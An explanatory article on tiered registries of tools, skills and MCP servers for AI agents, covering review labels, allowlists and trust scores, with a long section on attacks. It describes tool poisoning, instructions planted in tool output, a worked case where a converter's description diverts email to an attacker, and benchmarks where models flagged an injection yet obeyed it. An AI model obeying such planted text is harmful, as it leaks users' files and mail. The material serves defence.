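# Tiered tool registries for AI systems: curated and community tools, provenance and review

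## What is a tiered tool registry?

A tool registry is a catalogue of software that an AI system can call to do things such as search a database, send an email, edit a file or book a meeting. The person running the AI system, or sometimes the system itself, picks tools from the catalogue and connects them. Many registries accept tools from outside developers as well as from the company or project that runs the registry, and no operator can check every tool equally well. In a tiered registry, the registry's operator sorts tools into classes, called tiers, according to how closely it has checked them or how far it trusts their publishers. It usually shows the tier as a label beside the tool's name.

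Many of these tools reach AI systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. A program that offers tools through the protocol is called an MCP server.

### From a request to a tool and back

Suppose someone asks an AI application to find a free hour with a colleague this week and book the meeting. A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to check a calendar. The application first requests a list of tools from each Model Context Protocol (MCP) server it is connected to. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which is a machine-readable specification of the tool's inputs. According to the protocol's *Architecture overview*, the application then merges the lists from all its servers into one that the model can read.

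Google's MCP server for its calendar includes a tool called `suggest_time`. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* describes it in one sentence: "Suggests time periods across one or more calendars." The model chooses the tool by matching that sentence to the user's request, then fills in the inputs. Google requires the attendees' email addresses and the start and end of the period to search. For an hour-long meeting, the model should also set the minimum length to 60 minutes, since the default is 30. In its notes on these inputs, Google directs the model, for example, to give local times without an offset from universal time and to name a time zone only if the user has stated one. Because the model follows text that the tool's maker wrote, an attacker can hide harmful instructions in a tool's description, which is called tool poisoning.

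The application intercepts the model's call, routes it to the calendar server and puts the result back into the conversation. The result contains a list of free slots, at most five by default, and a list of people whose calendars the server could not check. The model has to read both lists, because if the colleague's address is in the second, the free slots don't account for that person's schedule.

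Booking needs another tool, `create_event`. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* lists a title, a start time and an end time as its required inputs. The model enters the slot it picked and adds the colleague as an attendee, and the server returns the event with an identifier and a link. By default Google also emails every attendee, so a mistake here reaches people outside the conversation.

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, calling tools and acting on the results. The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them without a person choosing each one. It recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to refuse any call.

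### Skills, plugins and registries

"Tool" is used broadly in this field, and here it means any function, service or instruction package that an AI system can call or load. The two calendar functions are tools in the narrow sense. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task seems to need it. Every skill has a file named SKILL.md. According to *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026), the agent at first sees only the skill's name and description, then reads the full file and any extra material once the task appears to match. A company could write a skill with its rules for meetings, such as which rooms to use and which afternoons to keep free, and an agent that had loaded it would call the same calendar tools with different inputs.

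Developers can now also deliver skills through MCP servers. Anthropic put this feature into public beta on 24 November (*MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude*, 2026). Users install nothing extra, and the skills change whenever the server does. A plugin bundles skills, MCP servers or other components into one installation. For example, *RADAAR*, a plugin listed on ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent, adds 94 tools for managing social media accounts, all of which pass their calls to the vendor's MCP server.

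The official MCP Registry, which the Model Context Protocol project opened in preview in September 2025, mainly stores each server's name, description, and where to download or reach it, as reported by the server's publisher. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected the whole registry in August 2026 and found no tool definitions in any of its 72,606 version records, because the format has no place for them. The project expects other organisations to build subregistries, which copy entries from the official list and add their own selection, ratings or checks. A subregistry might be the marketplace inside one AI application or a company's private list of approved servers.

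A curated tool is one that the registry's operator made, or chose after closer review. A community tool comes from an outside developer and has passed light checks or none. Tools of both kinds often do the same job. If an operator reviewed Google's calendar server and chose it, the server's `suggest_time`, which finds free slots in a Google calendar, would be a curated tool. The *suggest_meeting_times* page on Glama, another registry, lists an outside developer's tool that does the same. That tool's description mentions Google Calendar, but Google's own one-sentence description does not, so a model that saw only those two descriptions could reasonably pick the outside developer's tool.

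### How large the registries are

Three counts of the official MCP Registry show how quickly it grew in the second half of 2026. Kraishan counted distinct servers in August. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a snapshot of the latest version of each entry on 24 October. *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, a page from the third-party index AgentMarketIndex, gives a figure for 5 December that includes a handful of listings from outside the registry. Saha and colleagues give rounded totals for four skill registries.

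| Registry | Contents | Entries | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry | MCP servers | 21,643 | August 2026 | Kraishan |
| Official MCP Registry | MCP servers | 49,562 | 24 October 2026 | Wang and colleagues |
| Official MCP Registry, almost entirely | MCP servers | 78,140 | 5 December 2026 | AgentMarketIndex |
| LobeHub | Skills | 288,000 | May 2026 | Saha and colleagues |
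| Skills.sh | Skills | 91,000 | May 2026 | Saha and colleagues |
| ClawHub | Skills | 64,000 | May 2026 | Saha and colleagues |
| SkillsDirectory | Skills | 36,000 | May 2026 | Saha and colleagues |

The three MCP counts follow slightly different rules, but other evidence also points to growth. Wang and colleagues traced the history of 991 servers from a random sample of 1,000 and found that 581 had first appeared in roughly the two months before the October snapshot. Unofficial catalogues are large too. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports 45,340 servers for MCP World, which the Chinese company Baidu runs, 30,136 for MCP Market and 17,858 for MCP.so. Adding these figures together would count many servers more than once.

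A registry entry also doesn't guarantee that a tool works. Wang and colleagues could not reach 40 of their 1,000 sampled servers in October, and a month later they could not reach 119.

Use has grown along with supply. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) report in *Two Years of MCP Builders* that MCP's software development kits were downloaded more than 700 million times in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, compared with a little over 90 million in November 2025. Downloads are a better measure of building activity than of the number of people involved, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

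### Why operators admit strangers' tools

The original case for a shared protocol was that it would connect AI systems to more data sources and programs. Anthropic complained in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) that every new data source needed its own custom integration, which made connected systems hard to scale. With a common standard, someone who knows a data source or program can build the connection once for every AI application that supports the standard. This has produced servers that an AI company would be unlikely to commission. Soria Parra and Delimarsky mention one for the music program Ableton Live, whose developer wanted to make music by voice while looking after a baby, and another for a line of old Japanese computers.

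Review is slow and costs money. The official MCP Registry gained about 28,000 entries between Kraishan's count and the October snapshot, which is more than 300 a day. If each entry took one hour to review, a figure assumed only for illustration, keeping up would have required about forty people working eight hours a day, including weekends. That doesn't count reviewing new versions of existing entries. An operator that closely reviewed every entry would have to turn most developers away or leave them in a queue.

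Admitting everyone on equal terms carries its own risks. Kraishan points out that the code behind a registry name runs with access to the user's credentials, network position and files, and that tool registries largely lack the safeguards older package registries built up over a decade, such as signing and automated malware review. Tools also differ in how much harm an error can do. A wrong answer from `suggest_time` wastes a few minutes, while a wrong call to `create_event` sends out invitations.

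They differ even more in how many people use them. AgentMarketIndex had download counts for 24,806 of its listings. Over 30 days, the top 200 accounted for 84.9% of those downloads, and the top ten for about 65%. The index has no counts for the other 53,334 listings, and a download is not the same as a call from an AI agent, so actual usage could be distributed quite differently. But if it is nearly this concentrated, an operator could cover most of what people use by closely reviewing a few hundred tools, which is the practical argument for tiers. Those reviews would not help users who need one of the tens of thousands of other tools.

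### The older registries

Software distributors faced this problem long before AI agents existed and settled on different answers. Arch Linux has official repositories of packages built by its own maintainers, and a separate user repository where anyone with an account can post build scripts. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two other models. Apple's App Store and CRAN, the archive for the statistical language R, require strict manual review before publication. npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python packages, accept contributions from almost anyone after light checks.

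Pautsch and colleagues also look at removal, where the operator's power varies just as much. App stores can disable a malicious app remotely, and PyPI can withdraw a faulty release. Removal can also do damage, as when a trivial package called left-pad disappeared from npm and broke thousands of projects that depended on it.

The official MCP Registry is most like npm and PyPI. Developers publish their own entries, and the maintainers remove spam, malicious code and impersonations after someone reports them. However, the older models don't fully fit AI tools. A programmer who installs a package from npm has usually chosen it for a particular purpose, while an AI agent may have dozens of tools from several publishers available and choose among them at every step, relying mainly on their descriptions.

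### Listing, labelling and permission

An operator that accepts tools from strangers must decide separately whether to list each tool, how to label it, and what to let it do. A word like "verified" can obscure the differences between these decisions. Anthropic's Connectors Directory, a working registry of MCP servers that Anthropic calls "connectors", illustrates each decision separately.

Listing mainly affects who comes across a tool. Anthropic automatically scans each submission for compliance with its policies and, by default, lists it with the label Community. Every entry in the directory is eligible for Suggested Connectors, recommendations that appear in a chat when they seem relevant to the task, so a listed tool can reach people who never searched for one. People can still use an unlisted tool, because anyone with the server's address can add it to Claude as a custom connector without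 review by Anthropic.

The label shows how thoroughly a connector was checked. For the Verified label, reviewers at Anthropic test each of the connector's tools, a process the company describes as "higher touch and slower". The company warns that verification is not a security audit and that the developer can change the tools afterwards.

Permission is what a tool can do once someone has connected it, and Anthropic's labels have little effect on it. The label affects some extras, such as whether a connector can show embedded web pages, but a Community connector's tools get the same access as those of any other connector the user approves. Permission can also vary under the same label. Google's `suggest_time` works equally well with a credential that covers only free and busy times and with one that covers the whole calendar. A thoroughly reviewed tool may therefore have much narrower permissions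 than a tool from an unknown developer.

One organisation does not have to make all three decisions. The maintainers of the official MCP Registry decide only what stays listed, and they leave selection and rating to subregistries. The application's developer and the user mostly decide permission, for example through a prompt that asks for confirmation before a call is sent. A server can attach hints that mark its tools as read-only or destructive, and an application could use these to decide when to ask. But under the MCP specification, applications must treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The developer therefore needs another reason to trust the server, and a registry's tier could provide one.

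## What can a harmful tool do when an AI system can call it?

Once installed, a malicious package from npm or PyPI runs code that steals passwords or gives an attacker control of the computer. A harmful AI tool can do the same, but it can also do damage without running, through the text its maker wrote for the model. If the model follows the instructions in that text, it acts with whatever access the user has given it.

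| Kind of harm | What carries it | What has to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code | Scripts or a program that come with the tool | The code runs |
| Tool poisoning | The tool's description or other metadata | The model obeys the text |
| Interference between tools | One tool's description | The model misuses a different tool |
| Instructions in output | Data that a tool returns | The model obeys the text |
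| Excessive requests | Input fields or requested permissions | The user or the model hands over more than the job needs |
| Imitation | A trusted tool's name or description | The user or the model picks the wrong tool |
| Danger in an honest tool | The tool's normal function, or a bug | The model makes a mistake, or an outsider exploits the bug |

One tool can combine several of these. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of 3,944 malicious skills for testing detectors, labels each skill as code injection, prompt injection or a mixture of the two. Prompt injection happens when text reaches a model as data and the model follows it as an instruction.

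### The package, the tools it reaches and behaviour at run time

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, 2026) separates three layers at which a skill can be dangerous. The artifact layer is the package itself: its instructions, its scripts, any passwords left inside, and any mismatch between its stated purpose and its behaviour. The tool layer consists of the programs and MCP servers that the skill expects the agent to use. Its risk depends on which outside systems the agent can reach, what data can flow to them, and whether the agent can trust their descriptions. The runtime layer is what the agent does once it starts work.

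Checking one layer doesn't show that the others are safe. A reviewer can read a package before anyone installs it, but a clean package may still send the agent to a compromised server. Reading the package also can't show how an agent will behave. According to Koc and colleagues, finding that out generally requires running tests in an isolated environment and recording which tools the agent calls.

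Most skills are almost entirely prose. Koc and colleagues found code files in only about 10% of the 67,453 ClawHub skills they examined, and argue that the risk often lies in the text's instructions to a capable agent. *Poisoned Skills* (2026) tested how much harm text alone can cause. Harmless prompts led to almost no successful attacks, while maliciously altered skill files succeeded 45% of the time on average and up to 68.9%. Disguising the instructions with invisible characters or phonetic spelling gave the attacker no advantage over plain text.

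### Malicious code

Once code bundled with a tool is running, it can act without the model. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, points out that skills on OpenClaw run with the agent's full system privileges, so a script inside one can access whatever the agent can. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *SoK* a campaign in which malicious skills stole browser credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that programs use to log in to online services.

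Bhardwaj notes that an MCP server declares what inputs its tools accept but not what the tools can do. A file-search server running on the user's computer could also run other commands there, and the protocol cannot detect this. A server that runs on its maker's machines is normally more limited, since it has access only to what the application sends it.

In *COPEX*, Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026) built an example in which a malicious server returns a success message to the model while opening a connection that gives the attacker remote access. The model sees only an ordinary result. Birhan and colleagues assume that a model can base its decisions only on its fixed instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tools' responses. Even a well-trained model can't refuse an attack that doesn't appear in any of these.

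### Tool poisoning

The first public account of tool poisoning was Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025). The company's researchers gave Cursor, an AI coding agent, a tool for adding two numbers. The tool did add them, but it had an extra text input, and its description contained instructions for the model to fill that input with the contents of private files. Cursor read a private key for logging in to other computers and a configuration file that can hold credentials for other services, then sent both to the malicious server hosting the tool.

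Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation window left out most of the input, so the user could not see that it contained the key. Tool poisoning relies on the model reading the whole tool description while the user usually sees only a short summary.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *MCPTox* that an effective poisoned tool description includes a condition for when to act and a plausible reason, as well as the harmful action. They also took instructions that an older benchmark had hidden in tool output and moved them into descriptions. On one model, these succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for instructions written for descriptions. They hypothesize that the moved instructions rarely worked because tool output is the newest text the model has when it decides what to do next, while a description is one of many that have been there from the start.

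### Instructions in a tool's output

An attacker can put instructions in the content a tool returns, without publishing a tool. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells an agent to forward the last month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the email tool returns the message, including the hidden text, and a model that follows the hidden instructions forwards the internal messages. A review of the email tool would find nothing wrong, because the tool returned the email correctly.

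The maker of a malicious tool can also add harmful instructions to the tool's otherwise correct output. Because the tool's description contains none of them, a reviewer would have to call the tool, perhaps many times, to see them.

### A time-zone converter beside an email tool

Suppose a sales manager connects two tools to an AI agent. The first is a curated tool from the manager's email provider, which can read the mailbox and send messages in the manager's name. The second is a community tool that converts times between cities. It takes a time and two place names and has no access to the mailbox or any files. Its code runs on its maker's server and does exactly what is described in the listing.

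However, the converter's description also contains a passage that is worded as a technical rule about email and includes an address the converter's maker controls. The model reads this passage along with the email tool's description before the manager asks for anything. When the manager asks the agent to send a contract to a client, the model correctly chooses the email tool but enters the maker's address as the recipient. The email server receives a properly formed request from a logged-in user and sends the contract. The agent never calls the converter, so the conversation log shows only the trusted tool.

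Without the email tool, the converter could do little more than give wrong times. The email tool could still be misused through instructions in an incoming message if the converter were absent, but the converter's maker would have no influence over it. When the AI system can call both, a stranger's text can direct how it uses the manager's permission to send mail. Security researchers have long called this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. The software developer Simon Willison considers language models extremely vulnerable to it because they accept any text that sounds convincing. He also warns against combining private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out.

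Removing the email tool's permission to send would block this attack but not every version of it. The converter's maker could instead use the tool's description to tell the model to read the mailbox and copy what it finds into the converter's input, which goes to the maker's server whenever the agent calls the tool. A free-text input could carry whole messages, so restricting it to times and city names would mean that very little of the mail could leak this way.

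Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack on outgoing mail in Cursor, using its number-adding tool alongside a trusted email tool. The agent sent all emails to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient, and the changed address appeared only in the inputs to the email tool. A user who checked every recipient could catch this if the application displayed the address. A registry's reviewer is more likely to catch it, since a time-zone converter's description has no good reason to mention email, but the maker could add that text after approval.

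### Excessive requests, borrowed names and honest tools

Some harmful tools request more access than they need, such as the whole calendar when free and busy times would be enough, and a user in a hurry may agree. It is hard to tell from the request alone whether the developer is collecting data, planning a later feature or being careless.

Other harmful tools use the name of a trusted tool. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 45 attack scenarios, 14 of which involved a malicious server reusing a legitimate tool's name. The outcome depended partly on the framework, the software library that connects a model to its tools. Pydantic AI does not allow two tools to be registered under the same name, so it stopped all 14 scenarios before the model was involved. Overall, 16.6% of attacks on Pydantic AI succeeded, compared with 23% to 26% for nine other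 frameworks. Its rule blocks only identical names, so a name with one letter changed would presumably get through. None of the 12 frameworks in the study checked the content of tool descriptions.

Tools made without malicious intent can also do harm. Koc and colleagues mention skills that grant too much authority, store credentials insecurely or lack a warning that they can destroy data. They also argue that a risky skill may be legitimate and valuable if its developer documents it properly and the user runs it in a suitable setting. For example, a database tool may need to delete records, and the danger is then that a model deletes the wrong ones.

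Bugs are another danger, because they let other people misuse a well-meant program. *MCPSecBench* (2025) includes a real case, a flaw in the MCP client mcp-remote that let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer. Users of the faulty version lost the main protection a remote server offers, which is that its code stays on someone else's machine.

### How often models obey poisoned tools

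*MCPTox* was the first large benchmark of tool poisoning. Wang, Gao and colleagues gathered 353 real tools from 45 working MCP servers and built 1,348 malicious test cases around them. Each case adds a poisoned tool to a server's genuine ones and then gives the model an innocent request. The attack succeeds if the model tries to carry out the harmful action with a genuine tool. The model never needs to call the poisoned tool, so limiting that tool's permissions would not prevent the attack.

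Across 20 model settings, attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, with a high of 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. The most effective method, at 46.7%, was to alter the inputs of a call that the user had requested, as in the email example. When attacks failed, the model had usually ignored the instruction rather than refused it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. More capable models were often more vulnerable. For example, turning on step-by-step reasoning in the smallest Qwen3 model raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%.

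Shaikh and Montaruli tested newer models in July 2026 and executed the models' tool calls. They planted a secret in a file, gave each model five genuine tools for handling files and web requests, and ran a server to record whatever reached the attacker's address. They planned 9,720 trials, using 18 models in the 12 frameworks. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the trials that produced a result. The table gives the rates for nine of the models.

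| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The newer Claude models resisted the attacks much better than the older ones, but Mistral's newer model did worse than its predecessor. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that how much a developer invests in training against such attacks probably matters more than a model's size or age. They counted an attack as successful if the model made a call aimed at the attacker, and they confirmed that the secret arrived in only 12.1% of successes. This figure understates the danger because many of the attacker's tools in the test only recorded the call without sending anything on.

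A model's score also depends heavily on the benchmark. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in *MCPTox* and 3.6% of the time in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. The two studies used different attacks and different definitions of success, so neither figure predicts what share of real attacks would work.

Shaikh and Montaruli also saw models flag an attack and carry it out anyway. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model wrote that it had found a prompt injection and then made the tool call the attacker wanted. A test based only on what the model wrote could have counted these cases as successful defences.

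Results for skills vary just as widely. *SkillSecurer* (2026) summarises a benchmark called Skill-Inject, in which malicious instructions in skill files succeeded 7% to 17% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 57% to 83% of the time on Google's Gemini models. It also describes SkillJect, an automated system for poisoning skills, which succeeded 34% to 57% of the time on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6.

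### How far better models reduce the risk

Better resistance to malicious instructions can greatly reduce harms that depend on the model following them. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, poisoned tools worked on Nova Pro about half the time and on Claude Fable 5 about once in 230 trials. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports similarly low success rates for instructions hidden in content an agent reads. The security company Gray Swan ran this test with 1,804 attacks selected because they had worked on several models. An attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 overall and 0.0% of the time in tool-use scenarios. The lowest rate for another company's model was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

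These tests used fixed sets of attacks, and Shaikh and Montaruli point out that models may have seen similar ones in training. An attacker who adapts to the target does better. Anthropic reports results for an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios. Given 200 attempts at each of those scenarios against Fable 5.1, it succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and at least once in 31 scenarios. Adding detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts reduced this to 2.05% of attempts and 18 scenarios. Anthropic calls the test deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the target's setup and risk detection with every attempt.

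Publishing a harmful tool in a registry makes repeated attempts easier, since every installation gives the attacker another potential victim. In a hypothetical case, a poisoned tool that reached 50,000 users and worked on only 0.4% of them would still succeed against 200 people. Registry operators also can't choose which models their users run, so the same tool may almost never work on one user's model but work half the time on another's.

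A model's ability to resist attacks gives it little protection against those it cannot see. Birhan and colleagues tested nine models on 25 types of attack, which entered through the user's request, the client application, the tools or the network connection. The average success rate was 64.4%. Against Claude Opus 4.7, the most resistant model, it was 44.3% overall and 73.3% for attacks on the network connection. One network attack that redirects the connection to a different server succeeded against every model.

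*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) found a similar divide in WebMCP, a system that lets web pages offer tools to agents. Attacks on the protocol itself led GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to call the malicious tool 94% to 100% of the time, almost the same as older models. Attacks that relied only on the wording of a tool's description had average success rates between 0% and 59%, and most were less effective than on older models.

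## How do today's registries divide tools into tiers?

The word "verified" means something different in almost every registry that uses it. In Claude's Connectors Directory, it means Anthropic has tested the connector's tools. In Skilldex, an open-source registry for skills, it means Anthropic published the skill. In the catalogue run by Docker, whose software packages programs into isolated containers, every server counts as verified because it comes with a record of its origin and components. A tier's name is therefore a poor guide to its meaning, and it is more important to know how a tool gets into the tier and what that changes for users.

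### Open lists and selective copies

The official MCP Registry has no tiers. Publishers can list any server that is available to the public, as long as they control the GitHub account or web domain that appears in its name. The Model Context Protocol project calls the registry's data "deliberately unopinionated" and intends AI applications to read it through subregistries rather than directly. Subregistries are expected to refresh their copies about once an hour.

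The Model Context Protocol project recommends that each subregistry store the ratings, download counts or scan results it adds under a key containing its own name. Subregistries have no common scale for this data. If two of them scan the same calendar server and only one finds a problem, an application that reads only the other's results will show no warning.

The official registry relies on package registries such as npm, and on subregistries, to scan for malicious code, which can leave some servers unchecked. A remote server runs on its maker's machines and may have no package for npm to scan. If the subregistry adds only star ratings, none of these registries has checked the server's behaviour.

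The registry was still in preview in October 2026, more than a year after its launch, and its documentation warned that data could be reset. Its charter listed general availability as a goal but set no date (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

GitHub, the code-hosting company, runs a much more selective list. It had about 97 servers on 18 May 2026, while the official registry had more than 20,000 by that August. When GitHub launched the list, it planned for servers published in the official registry to appear there automatically. A developer who posts as Wolfe-Jam published six servers in the official registry, but none were on GitHub's list on 18 May. A GitHub employee then explained that staff still add each new server by hand, although later versions of an accepted server can appear automatically. The employee could not give the selection criteria and passed the question to the product team.

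### Labels within one directory

In Claude's directory, a connector's label affects what users see but not what the connector's tools can access. Verified connectors have a checkmark. Community connectors have a text label, and before connecting one, users see a reminder that nobody has reviewed it in depth. Connectors that users add by address are labeled Custom.

Developers can't apply for the Verified label. An automated process flags listings that seem highly useful to Claude users, and Anthropic may then send them to reviewers. This focuses reviews on the connectors that will benefit the most people, which makes sense if use is as concentrated as download counts suggest. But the process selects for usefulness rather than risk, so a connector that lets a few hundred companies pay invoices could remain Community while a popular weather connector gets a full review. A connector may therefore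 lack the checkmark only because few people use it.

The Custom label can also mislead. If a provider moves its server to a new address and updates the listing, Anthropic keeps existing connections working but shows them as Custom because they no longer match the directory. A user's Verified connector could therefore lose that label even though its tools had not changed.

OpenAI started with a single minimum standard. Its *Plugin guidelines* apply that standard to every plugin in the directory shared by ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. Developers must confirm their identity, publish a privacy policy and describe each tool accurately. Some rules address attacks that rely on text. For example, a plugin's descriptions may not manipulate how the model uses other plugins, which would rule out a time-zone converter that redirects email. Tools also may not ask for the whole conversation just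 in case it proves useful.

Even with one threshold for all plugins, OpenAI offers better placement and proactive suggestions to those that are useful and popular with users. According to TechRadar's *Here are 5 ChatGPT plugins that I actually use*, the rankings now favour plugins that people keep using after installing them.

By late November 2026 OpenAI had also added a visible upper tier, marked by a badge called OpenAI Verified. *Plugins in ChatGPT* says the badge is for plugins from selected developers that OpenAI has reviewed for quality, reliability and usefulness. Like Anthropic, OpenAI decides which tools to consider and warns that the label doesn't replace a security review. OpenAI doesn't describe any extra access for verified plugins, and each connected app keeps its own sign-in and approval rules. Company administrators can export the public catalogue with each plugin's verification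 status, so they could use the badge as a first filter when deciding what to allow.

Both companies leave further decisions to business customers. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an owner normally has to add a connector before members can use it. On ChatGPT's Enterprise plan, members can use plugins by default, but they need an administrator's permission to upload plugins or create ones that use MCP servers.

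### Labels for origin and maturity

Docker has changed what its tiers mean. When it opened its catalogue to outside developers in July 2025, it let them choose between two tiers (Docker, 2025). Docker packaged and signed "Docker-built" servers, listed their components and kept scanning them for known vulnerabilities. Developers packaged and maintained "community-built" servers themselves. Both kinds ran in containers, which limited their access to the rest of the computer. A developer could choose the lower, community-built tier just to keep control of the build, and could switch later.

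Five months later, Docker (2025) introduced icons that show whether a server comes from a "known publisher" or from the community. Docker reviews the code in both cases. Its example of a known publisher is Amazon Web Services, while a general server for fetching web pages carries the community icon. The meaning of "community" had changed from who packaged a server to who maintained it.

In December 2026 Docker's catalogue listed more than 300 servers, and Docker said that it now built and signed all those that run on the user's computer. The catalogue also includes remote servers, which Docker's containers can't confine. Docker's *MCP Toolkit FAQs* describes the company's security measures as "best-effort" and not yet exhaustive.

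OpenAI's repository of Codex skills sorts them by maturity. Vaughan (2026), in *The Official OpenAI Skills Catalogue*, counted five system skills in May, including one that generates images and one that installs other skills. The repository also had 38 curated skills, which Vaughan describes as ready for production, and a folder of experimental prototypes released for feedback.

The maturity tier mainly affects how much effort installation takes. OpenAI includes system skills with Codex, so users don't have to install them. Users can install a curated skill by giving its name, but for an experimental skill they must specify the folder or web address. This makes it harder to install an experimental skill by accident, but anyone can still try one.

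### Verdicts on the skill itself

ClawHub labels skills already in its open registry as clean, suspicious or malicious. According to Bhardwaj, publishing a skill there in February 2026 required no formal review, signature or declaration of what the skill could access.

A scan verdict is separate from a label such as Verified or Community. A skill marked clean may still be useless, and the registry may not have chosen or recommended it. A scanner could mark a large company's backup skill as suspicious because the skill reads many files, and mark a stranger's skill as clean because the scan found nothing. Bhardwaj quotes the documentation for Cisco's skill scanner, which warns that "no findings does not mean no risk."

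Skills.sh, another skill registry, shows verdicts from an outside auditor. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *chatgpt-apps* (2026), an audit dated 25 March 2026, gives one of OpenAI's skills a "Pass" and a risk level of "SAFE". It also includes the auditor's reasons, for example that a script that writes files to a folder the user chooses is normal for a program that sets up new projects. Readers can judge that reasoning and see how old the verdict is, which they couldn't do with a bare "clean".

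### Catalogues that control what can run

With most of these registries, users can still run unlisted tools. A company can remove that option by making its own registry the only permitted source. GitHub's *Restrict MCP server access to a custom registry* describes a choice between "Allow all" and "Registry only" for Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant. Under "Registry only", the servers listed in the company's registry are the only ones allowed to run.

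GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* explains that users can bypass the setting by editing a configuration file, because Copilot compares only the server's name or identifier with the registry. GitHub now recommends a separate list of allowed and denied servers, introduced in its *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026). Administrators can identify a remote server by its address and a local one by the exact command that starts it. They can also use names, but GitHub warns that this provides no security because users can rename servers.

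These systems also need a rule for when the list can't be read. GitHub's newer system blocks servers if the configuration is malformed. The coding agent Amp has a similar feature, *MCP Registry Allowlist*, which blocks all MCP servers if the company's registry is unreachable. This is safer than allowing everything, but a registry outage then interrupts everyone's work.

A private catalogue can also limit what an agent finds. Docker lets agents search for servers and add them during a conversation. If a company supplies a catalogue of 20 approved servers, the agent searches only those 20 instead of the full 300 or more.

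### The case for two tiers

In *Skilldex*, Saha and Hemanth (2026) argue for exactly two tiers. The maintainers of their registry reserve the verified tier for skills that Anthropic has officially published. Anyone with a GitHub account can publish a community skill, but no automated process can promote it to the verified tier. Users can install skills from either tier, because Saha and Hemanth believe that strict gatekeeping drives users to find workarounds.

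They argue against finer scales because star ratings, reputation points and promotion ladders all inflate. As more tools collect high marks, the marks become less informative. A fixed boundary based on who published the skill is much harder to manipulate, since a developer can't cross it by gathering favourable reviews or downloads.

This is a good argument against letting users' ratings determine a tier, but a weaker one against tiers in general. Saha and Hemanth cite a study of feedback on online trades, where ratings are biased because some traders leave no feedback. An operator that awards a tier only after a fixed test doesn't have this problem, however many tiers it has. Inflation seems to depend more on who awards the marks, and for what, than on the number of tiers.

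The strict boundary also puts a bank's official skill in the same tier as one from an account opened yesterday, which leaves users to find out for themselves which one is official.

Skilldex also scores each skill from 0 to 100 for how well it follows Anthropic's format. For example, a description of at least 30 words earns 10 points, and a file of no more than 500 lines earns 15. Saha and Hemanth stress that the score doesn't measure whether a skill works well. It doesn't measure safety either, so a malicious skill could score 100.

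### The case for four levels

Bhardwaj proposes four levels, L0 to L3, based on a numerical trust score. The score combines four signals, each between 0 and 1: provenance (P), or evidence of where the skill came from; behaviour (B), from analysis of what it can do; community (C), or how widely people use it; and history (H), or how reliable it has been. With the default weights, the formula is:

T = 0.3P + 0.3B + 0.2C + 0.2H

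If the skill depends on other skills, the system multiplies its score by the lowest score among them. It then multiplies the result by e^(−0.01*t*), where *t* is the number of days since the last update, so the score halves about every 69 days. An update resets *t* to zero, and the system evaluates all four signals again.

| Level | Name | Score |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Unsigned | Below 0.25 |
| L1 | Signed | 0.25 to below 0.50 |
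| L2 | Community verified | 0.50 to below 0.75 |
| L3 | Formally verified | 0.75 or above |

Suppose a skill for booking meetings scores 1 for provenance, 1 for behaviour, 0.8 for community and 0.7 for history. Its own score is 0.90, enough for L3. But it relies on a calendar skill that scores 0.80, so its effective score is 0.72 and it falls to L2. If its developer publishes no update for 40 days, the score drops to about 0.48 and the skill falls to L1.

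A scale like this gives companies more choice than two tiers do. One company might require L2 for any skill it uses in production, while another accepts L1 for experiments. Bhardwaj also proves that more positive evidence never lowers a score, so developers aren't penalised for signing a skill or fixing a flaw.

However, the names of the levels don't match the formula. A skill with perfect provenance, community and history scores but only 0.2 for behaviour would get 0.76 and be labelled "formally verified". Another with no provenance but perfect scores elsewhere would get 0.70, which puts it a level above "signed". Bhardwaj describes L3 skills as having passed formal analysis, but the thresholds alone don't ensure this. A minimum score for each signal would fix this.

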